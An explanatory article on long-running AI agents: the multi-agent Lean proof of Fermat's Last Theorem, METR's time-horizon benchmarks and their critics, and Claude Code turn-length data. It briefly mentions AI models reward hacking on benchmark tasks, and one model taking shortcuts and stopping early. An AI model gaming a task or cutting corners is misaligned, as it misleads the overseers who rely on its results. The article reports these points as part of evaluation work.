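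Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, which began in the early hours of 7 August 2026. By the end of the second day, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, but they finished it that evening. On the sixth day, they passed 10,000 theorems. They proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August, and the main theorem followed within seconds. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate.

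People wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Anthropic quotes one instruction, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also built on a lot of human work. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another formalization. The proof they formalized was already known.

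### How Prove2Me divides a proof

The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform built by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic and started the Fermat project. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that the platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs. In the Fermat run, work on a statement went roughly as follows:

1. An agent posts the statement in Lean without a proof, along with a description in ordinary language.
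2. Other agents check that it is true as written.
3. An agent submits a proof, which may use other statements on the platform, even ones that nobody has proved yet.
4. Prove2Me checks this proof, taking the statements it uses as given. Any that are still unproved become open tasks.
5. When agents have proved all of these, the platform marks the original statement as proved.

If theorem A follows from B and C, one agent can prove that implication before anyone has proved B or C. Two others can then work on B and C without reading the proof of A. Repeating this produces a dependency graph, with the main theorem at the top and open tasks at the bottom. An agent that has just started, or has lost its earlier context, can look up the remaining tasks there.

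Nobody can edit a published statement, so a proof can't be broken by someone rewording a statement it relies on. Separating statements from proofs also saves computing time. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one proof makes Lean recompile everything that depends on it. On Prove2Me, other proofs rely only on the statement, so they don't need recompiling. Agents can also search the descriptions for theorems to reuse.

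The graph must have no loops. Otherwise, the proof of B could rely on C while the proof of C relied on B, and the platform would accept both even though neither had been proved. Anthropic's team therefore planned to check for loops after the run.

### How agents checked one another

Lean checks whether a proof establishes its statement, but it can't identify a false statement before an agent tries to prove it. A false lemma would not have made the final theorem wrong, because Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma. But agents could have spent hours trying to prove it, and every proof that relied on it would have needed replacing.

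Reviews caught several of these errors early, according to Anthropic. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at about 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and proved the whole branch above it by 12:54 p.m. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case without calculating it. Another agent calculated it and found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof. That evening, another agent's objection led a reviewer to reconsider a second lemma it had approved, and it found two mistakes in its own reasoning.

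In these examples, the reviewers sometimes disagreed, and their disagreements were useful. The examples can't show how often reviews failed, because Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts and Anthropic didn't say how many statements were false.

### What 6,300 tokens a second implies

The agents wrote about six billion tokens in eleven days, an average of about 6,300 per second. If a single agent wrote 100 tokens per second without stopping, it would need almost two years to write that many. On average, the team proved one of the theorems in the final proof every 32 seconds.

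Three other team runs are included for comparison. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents spent eleven days in May translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. Willison reports that they wrote 690 million tokens. The browser row comes from a status screen in Willison's interview with Lin. The screen shows one machine 46 hours into a run, with nine planners and 111 active tasks. The row is based on the assumption that one of the screen's counters shows tokens written.

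| Run | Agents at once | Tokens written | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, two weeks | 16 | 140 million | 116 | 7 |
| Bun, 11 days | Up to 64 | 690 million | 730 | 11 |
| Browser, one machine, 46 hours | About 120 | 514 million | 3,100 | 26 |
| Fermat, 11 days | "Dozens" | 6 billion | 6,300 | 105, if there were 60 |

At the per-agent rates of the other three runs, it would take about 240 to 870 agents to write 6,300 tokens per second. Anthropic's count of "dozens" of agents may leave out subagents, or each agent may have written unusually fast. The higher speed could come from the long reasoning that mathematics requires between tool calls, or from faster hardware for an internal model. In either case, most of the work happened in parallel.

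### Whether eleven days is one run

The eleven days count as one run because the goal stayed the same and each day's proofs built on those of earlier days. People sent comments along the way, so the run was not one uninterrupted turn. It is also unclear whether any single agent worked for all eleven days, because Anthropic has not published the number of sessions or how long they lasted. On the tenth day, one agent referred to a proof it had written "on Friday", two days earlier, but it could have learned this from a record.

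The eleven days of work on Bun are harder to count as a single run. Sumner used about 50 separate workflows, monitored them for most of that time and had Claude change them when something went wrong. The work involved much more human direction than the Fermat project, which also lasted eleven days.

How long a team runs also depends on its size. The Fermat proof would probably have taken longer with half as many agents, but that would not have shown that any agent could keep working for longer.

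### Why the earlier attempts failed

Several attempts to formalize the theorem failed before the August run. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia group DAPLab. The group concludes that an agent's environment matters as much as the model.

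Prove2Me provides a shared record of what is proved and what is still open, which fits the way the earlier attempts failed, but nobody has shown that the platform was the only important change. Anthropic describes the model that succeeded as an internal one roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and has not named the model or models used in the failed attempts. If the later model was better, that may explain part of the success. The number of agents, the budget and the instructions could also have changed.

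The final run also started with material from the failed runs, which supplied roughly 735,000 lines of the finished proof, or about 7% of its non-boilerplate lines. The agents in the failed runs could evidently write correct Lean, so their trouble was probably in organising the work, not just in proving theorems. But the reused lines gave the final team a head start, and the people running it had seen what went wrong.

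In one project by Chen and colleagues, six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines. Another organisation had used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook. The Prove2Me project used newer models as well as a new platform. Chen and colleagues, who are more cautious than their own group's announcement, say they can't separate the effect of the models from that of the platform, and they leave a controlled test to future work.

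If the Fermat run cost about as much per token written as the compiler or Bun did, repeating it without Prove2Me would cost between $0.9 million and $1.4 million at list prices. A fair comparison would need several such runs.

Cursor ran a much cheaper comparison in July 2026. It had its old and new team scaffolds rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, using the same models and time limit. The new scaffold added, among other things, neutral agents to settle conflicting changes, shared records of design decisions and several kinds of reviewer. After four hours, the new teams passed between 73% and 85% of the hidden tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones. Lin gives the most detail about the teams using the model Grok 4.5:

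| Measure | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cursor paused it before two hours | 80% of tests passed at four hours |
| Conflicting changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old team made commits at about 70 times the new team's rate, but much of that activity seems to have been agents undoing or duplicating each other's work. This is good evidence that the scaffold can determine whether a team makes progress when the model stays the same. It doesn't prove how much the scaffold contributes in general, because Cursor was testing its own product on a task it knew the old version had struggled with, and it changed many parts at once.

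The model also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol went into runaway spirals in this test, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead. In the browser project, Lin had found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused much better than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor credited both smarter models that stay coherent for longer and its software for managing hundreds of agents. Most likely, the Fermat run needed a strong model to produce the individual proofs and Prove2Me to combine them, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

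### How much depended on the checker

Lean removes much of the danger of compounding errors. If the agents had written 29,511 proofs without a checker, and each had a 99.99% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 5%. At 99.9%, it would be practically zero. Lean rejects a wrong proof, so the agent has to try again and later work doesn't build on the error. Lean also makes parts of a failed project safe to reuse, as with the 7%.

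However, a strict checker was not enough by itself. The agents in the failed attempts also wrote Lean code, and they still lost track of the project. Lean can reject a wrong proof, but it doesn't choose the next theorem to prove or check whether another agent is already working on it.

Strict checking can slow a team down if its members share one codebase. When Cursor required every browser commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole team, and many agents would try to fix it at the same time. Lin explains that Cursor chose to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors instead. Prove2Me could reject every faulty proof without stopping the other agents because it checked each proof separately.

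That separation made the finished proof untidy. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. The project also proves the major theorems only in the special cases required for this argument, so other mathematicians can't use them as general results.

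Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made a nonsensical short proof of the theorem appear correct. Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers for the same piece of text, a contradiction that could be used to "prove" anything. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, and the trick left behind a visible extra assumption, or axiom.

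The Claude proof passed checks that would have exposed this trick. After the run, Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the result had used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. An outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and an independently written version of Lean's kernel accepted the whole proof.

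Ordinary software tests can't offer the same assurance, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. Bun's Rust version passed the project's entire existing test suite before the developers adopted it, but Anthropic reports that 19 regressions, or newly broken features, turned up afterwards.

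## Tests of task length and what they say about run length

The runs described so far can't be compared directly, because each had a different task, scaffold and amount of human help. METR gives many models the same tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the human task time at which the model succeeds half the time. METR chose to measure task length partly because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

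### From human times to a horizon

The second version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026) gives examples in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes about eight hours. The hardest tasks, such as fixing the controls of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, take about 30 hours.

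METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to numbers that differ by multiples (for one hour and four hours, it is two hours). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
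2. It chooses a scaffold for the model using a small, separate set of tasks.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time.
4. Software scores the runs, and people review any that look like reward hacking.
5. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human task time. If t is the human task time and h is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

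P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then (h/t)^β.

In an invented example, a model attempts five tasks six times each:

| Human task time | Successes in six runs | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 5 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 1 to 1 |
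| 4 hours | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 1 to 5 |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through all five points, since the odds of success at each point equal two hours divided by the task's length. The 50% horizon is therefore two hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at a task length of 30 minutes.

GPT-5's horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on most tasks of about that length its chance of success was far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

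### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The figures below come from METR and Lee. Where METR remeasured a model for version 1.1, the table gives the new estimate.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
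| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

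The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the models failed, and it needs failures on long tasks to put an upper limit on a horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which probably explains why the published figure is now 12 hours instead of 14.5. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

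Even so, models were ahead of the long-run trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, estimates that at the 2019–2025 growth rate, the best horizon would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May.

How fast the horizon grew depends on the starting date and on the version of the test:

| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
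|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while 89 days means about 17 times. The top row is the same in both versions partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models.

The differences in the other rows come mostly from the tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR also switched to different software for running the agents, but this mattered less. On the same tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes with the old software and 59 with the new, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 minutes to 270.

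### Faster growth after reasoning models

Horizons grew faster after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The figures in the table imply that horizons doubled every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the bottom of its interval, the second doubling time would be 4.8 months.

These numbers may understate the change in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly rose with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily above that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range,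 and nearly all progress since has been above 30 minutes.

Growth was faster in the period when developers trained models by reinforcement learning, first on reasoning and then on tool use. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both trained this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI found no comparable speed-up on another benchmark, which gives models no external tools, though it had little earlier data to compare with. One would expect this pattern if training on checkable tasks caused much of the growth.

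But there was no sudden leap when developers scaled up this training. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two hours on the version of the test then in use. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. The models of 2025 also differed from earlier ones in size, data and the computing power they used per answer, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell how much of the growth came from agent training.

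Scaffolds are a less likely cause. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to harnesses, code interpreters and other tools around the model. METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, described earlier, found no clear advantage for the commercial products. That doesn't rule out Marcus's explanation entirely, because METR's simpler scaffolds also let the model run code and test its work.

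### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that were more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

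The results on the open-ended tasks were different. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at design. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

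Unlike an agent fixing a program, an agent designing an evaluation may not find out that its idea is useless until an expert reads the finished work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) similarly reported that agents still struggled where they had no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information on their own initiative. Consistent with this, OpenAI's agents do worse on the company's own research tasks than on METR's original ones. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

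### Deriving Ord's half-life

The half-life model that Ord proposed in 2025 and later withdrew assumes a constant failure rate per minute of human task time. Its formula follows from the pⁿ rule. Let λ be the failure rate and divide a task of t minutes into n equal pieces. For small pieces, the chance of failing in any one of them is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through them all is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

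S(t) = exp(−λt).

The horizon for a success rate p is the task length t at which exp(−λt) equals p, so t = −ln(p)/λ. If the failure rate λ is 1% per minute, the 50% horizon is 69 minutes, the 80% horizon is 22 minutes and the 99% horizon is one minute.

The ratio between two horizons doesn't depend on λ, so the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every model. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50%, and 99% reliability about four years after reaching 50%.

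Ord noticed that people didn't fit the formula. METR's human testers succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that share should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. Or the graph may have combined people of different ability, with the stronger ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

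### Comparing the prediction with newer models

When Ord wrote, the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error of 0.32. The next table adds figures for o3 and GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. All rows but the last use the first version of METR's test.

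| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
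| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours 9 minutes | About 4 hours | 0.25 or less |

Every ratio is below 0.32, and Opus 4.5's is less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's 50% horizon but could do tasks only two minutes longer at 80% reliability. The ratio didn't keep falling, since Mythos Preview's may be as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of the variation is noise, because METR's curve has only two parameters and a few odd failures on very short tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon.

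A low ratio means that success falls more slowly with task length than it would with a single half-life. For Opus 4.5, the measured ratio implies β ≈ 0.58. At twice its horizon, METR's curve predicts 40% success and Ord's formula predicts 25%. At ten times its horizon, or about 48 hours, they predict 21% and 0.1%. METR had no 48-hour tasks in that set to test these last two predictions, so neither is very reliable, but the gap between them shows how much a forecast for multi-day work can depend on the choice of curve.

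These ratios don't rule out a constant failure rate within each task. According to Zhao, a mixture of tasks that each have their own constant rate can produce METR's curve if the curve's ratio is 0.25 or less, as it is for all five models. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

Repeated runs provide a stricter test. If the chance of success on a task is exp(−λt), the chance that four separate runs all succeed is exp(−λt)⁴ = exp(−4λt), the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task four times as long. So the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. This holds even if λ differs from task to task, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is similar at every length. An analysis that Zhao cites found that the four-run horizon in METR's data was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary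 one. Another found that all runs of a task by the same model had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Agents therefore repeat their successes and failures more consistently than a constant rate predicts. This may be because the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, as Zhao's analysis suggested for five leading models. It may also be because the time a task takes a human is a loose guide to its difficulty, so some two-hour tasks need a skill the model lacks and others don't. Runs launched together can also share a technical fault. Zhao concludes that telling the first two explanations apart would take experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths.

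*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly that kind, with 10,664 runs on several families of artificial tasks that could be made longer. A constant failure rate was the best fit for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In some of the others, a strong model was almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. The kind of task affected the rate of decline nearly as much as the model did. A half-life therefore seems a reasonable description of one model on one kind of repetitive task, but not of a model in general.

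### What a larger budget buys

The time horizon doesn't show whether an agent that has failed would succeed with more time or money. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024 and later included in the time-horizon test, was better suited to this question because solutions to its machine-learning research problems can be improved gradually. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most human experts could make progress in a full eight hours. Across its earlier tests, METR saw agents beat people on small budgets and fall behind on larger ones.

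METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in 2026, measures that pattern. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had made 82 improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

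Six models then started from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR checked the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that they were random noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

An agent with a $3,300 horizon is worth hiring for a $1,000 attempt at this problem but not for a $10,000 one, because the later part of a long run achieves less than a person would for the same money. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle. Many weren't very original, though, and that may be why returns fell.

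METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain. The comparison may also understate the agents' performance, because they started from a program that people had already improved many times, while the human figure includes the easier early gains. The test covers only one problem, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. Still, it is more informative about long runs than a pass-or-fail score, because it shows what additional spending achieves.

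### Criticisms of the test and METR's replies

METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for one task. By early 2026 METR had acknowledged that its expanded set was nearly saturated, and the longer tasks in its November update are its main response.

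Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results in several ways. Counting people's failed attempts, for instance, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the check did not test.

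Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It thinks its times are probably too long, if anything, because people work more slowly on a project that is new to them. A two-hour task is thus one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and a regular member of the team might need much less time.

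*The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, praises the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. One task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, but it is not necessarily harder for a model than every ten-hour task. Ord made a similar point about spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly and models may not, and long routine calculations, where the reverse is true. On average, human time does predict success within METR's set of tasks, but the horizon is unreliable for predicting success on one particular job or in another field.

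METR largely agrees with the criticism that its tasks are too clean. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by software, and they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that can't be undone. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

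Another objection, from Marcus, is that the 50% threshold is a low bar. He points out that METR's tasks would still leave plenty of room to distinguish models at 80% or 95%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that one broken task could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at the same pace because those at 50% and 80% have done so, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the original study. That seems reasonable for the trend, but it doesn't help someone who needs a reliable agent today, as Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon at 80% shows.

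Naam argues that agents' time horizons on real work are falling further behind METR's estimates. If the ratio between the two were constant, METR's growth rate would still be right. By Naam's calculation, estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 to 41 times as long as the tasks that agents complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. Part of the difference comes from comparing a newcomer's time with a specialist's, and four months is a short period to judge a trend by. Even so, this objection is more serious than the uncertainty about human times because it concerns the growth rate.

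### A 16-hour horizon and a 16-hour run

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster, take fewer actions and look up less.

Suppose a task takes skilled people 16 hours, and an agent with a 16-hour horizon attempts it six times:

| Attempt | Steps | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 2 hours | Success |
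| 2 | 300 | 2 hours 30 minutes | Success |
| 3 | 360 | 3 hours | Success |
| 4 | 80 | 40 minutes | Submits a wrong answer |
| 5 | 210 | 1 hour 45 minutes | Submits a wrong answer |
| 6 | 600 | 5 hours | Reaches its token limit |

The numbers are invented, but they fit the definition. The agent succeeds in half its attempts at a 16-hour task, but none of its runs lasts 16 hours, and the longest run fails.

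An agent can also run for a long time on short tasks. METR gives the example of 1,000 mathematics problems that would each take a person an hour. If an agent needs ten minutes for each and does them one after another, it runs for almost seven days. METR would still count this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent and could be split among many agents. The Fermat proof falls between this and a single long task. Agents could prove many of its theorems separately, but the proofs had to fit into one plan, so its eleven days can't be converted into a time horizon.

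Longer horizons make longer runs possible because people can give the agent bigger jobs. If agents always worked six times as fast as people, GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon would correspond to about 35 seconds of work, and Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would correspond to 2 hours 40 minutes. That is still far shorter than the multi-day runs, which also depended on teams of agents or automatic checks.

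## Usage logs: how long deployed agents run

Companies that sell agents can measure how long customers let them work. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents, including its coding product Claude Code. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Later data from Claude Code and from OpenAI's researchers show agents doing more on their own, but much of the growth in running time comes from people using several agents at once.

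### How long a turn lasts in Claude Code

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it stopped for any reason. The figures cover interactive sessions, in which a person is using the program, but not runs started by a script.

The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, according to a later Anthropic study, so about one session in 250 would include a turn this long.

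The figure declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks.

Anthropic also found that, in its own staff's sessions, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. The intervention average covers all sessions, not just those with the hardest tasks. If staff had begun to split their work into shorter sessions, interventions per session would have fallen even with the same amount of supervision.

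Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The internal results partly support this, because staff intervened less and got better results. The contrast between turn lengths in the logs and METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker support. If the model works six times as fast as a person, it would finish a person's five-hour task in 50 minutes, which is close to the longest turns in the logs. Most turns are far shorter, but most requests probably don't need that much work.

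### What smooth growth can show

Anthropic took the smooth growth across model releases as a sign that better models were not the only cause. It suggested that users' growing trust, their more ambitious tasks, and improvements to the product also contributed.

The conclusion is probably right, but the smoothness of the rise is weak evidence for it. People switch to a new model at different times, and they need time to learn which larger jobs it can handle. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the start of the period and Opus 4.5 in November, so the rise might have been gradual because users were slowly discovering what two better models could do. Some of what Anthropic calls trust would then be a delayed effect of capability.

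The trend is less smooth when the data is separated by model. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used records from companies' Claude Code accounts in spring 2026. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held steady at around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes soon after the release and settled near 90 by late April. The first people to try Opus 4.7 may have been heavy users who gave it their biggest jobs. The newsletter Latent Space also interprets Anthropic's chart as showing a recovery from the January dip when Opus 4.6 came out. New releases seem to affect the longest turns, at least for a few weeks.

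Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides better evidence that users affect how much an agent does on its own. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which Claude rated each user's understanding of the task on a five-point scale. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's to about 12. Some of this gap arises because experts bring different work. Among similar tasks done in the same month with the same family of models, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom of the scale to the top.

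Several other changes affect turn length, and most of them make the growth look smaller than it was:

- **New users.** In Jellyfish's data, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94. Suppose long turns thin out at the same rate in Anthropic's data, and newcomers who never start long turns come to make up half of all turns. The 99.9th percentile would fall from 45 minutes to about 31, even if the existing users changed nothing. This is easily enough to explain the dip, and new users were also joining during the rise.
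- **Faster models.** Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn includes 18 minutes of waiting for tests, Fast Mode would cut it to about 29 minutes with no change in the work. Anthropic introduced it too late to affect the rise, but it would shorten turns in later data.
- **Subagents.** Parallel subagents also shorten a turn without reducing the work.
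- **Unattended runs.** Anthropic's June study acknowledges that the non-interactive use it excludes is a substantial share of activity. Many of the longest runs are probably in that share, since nobody needs to sit at the keyboard for them.

Together, these suggest the near-doubling understates how much more work some people were handing over in one go. A turn can also get longer for less impressive reasons, such as a slow test suite or a model that asks fewer questions.

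### Approvals, interruptions and questions

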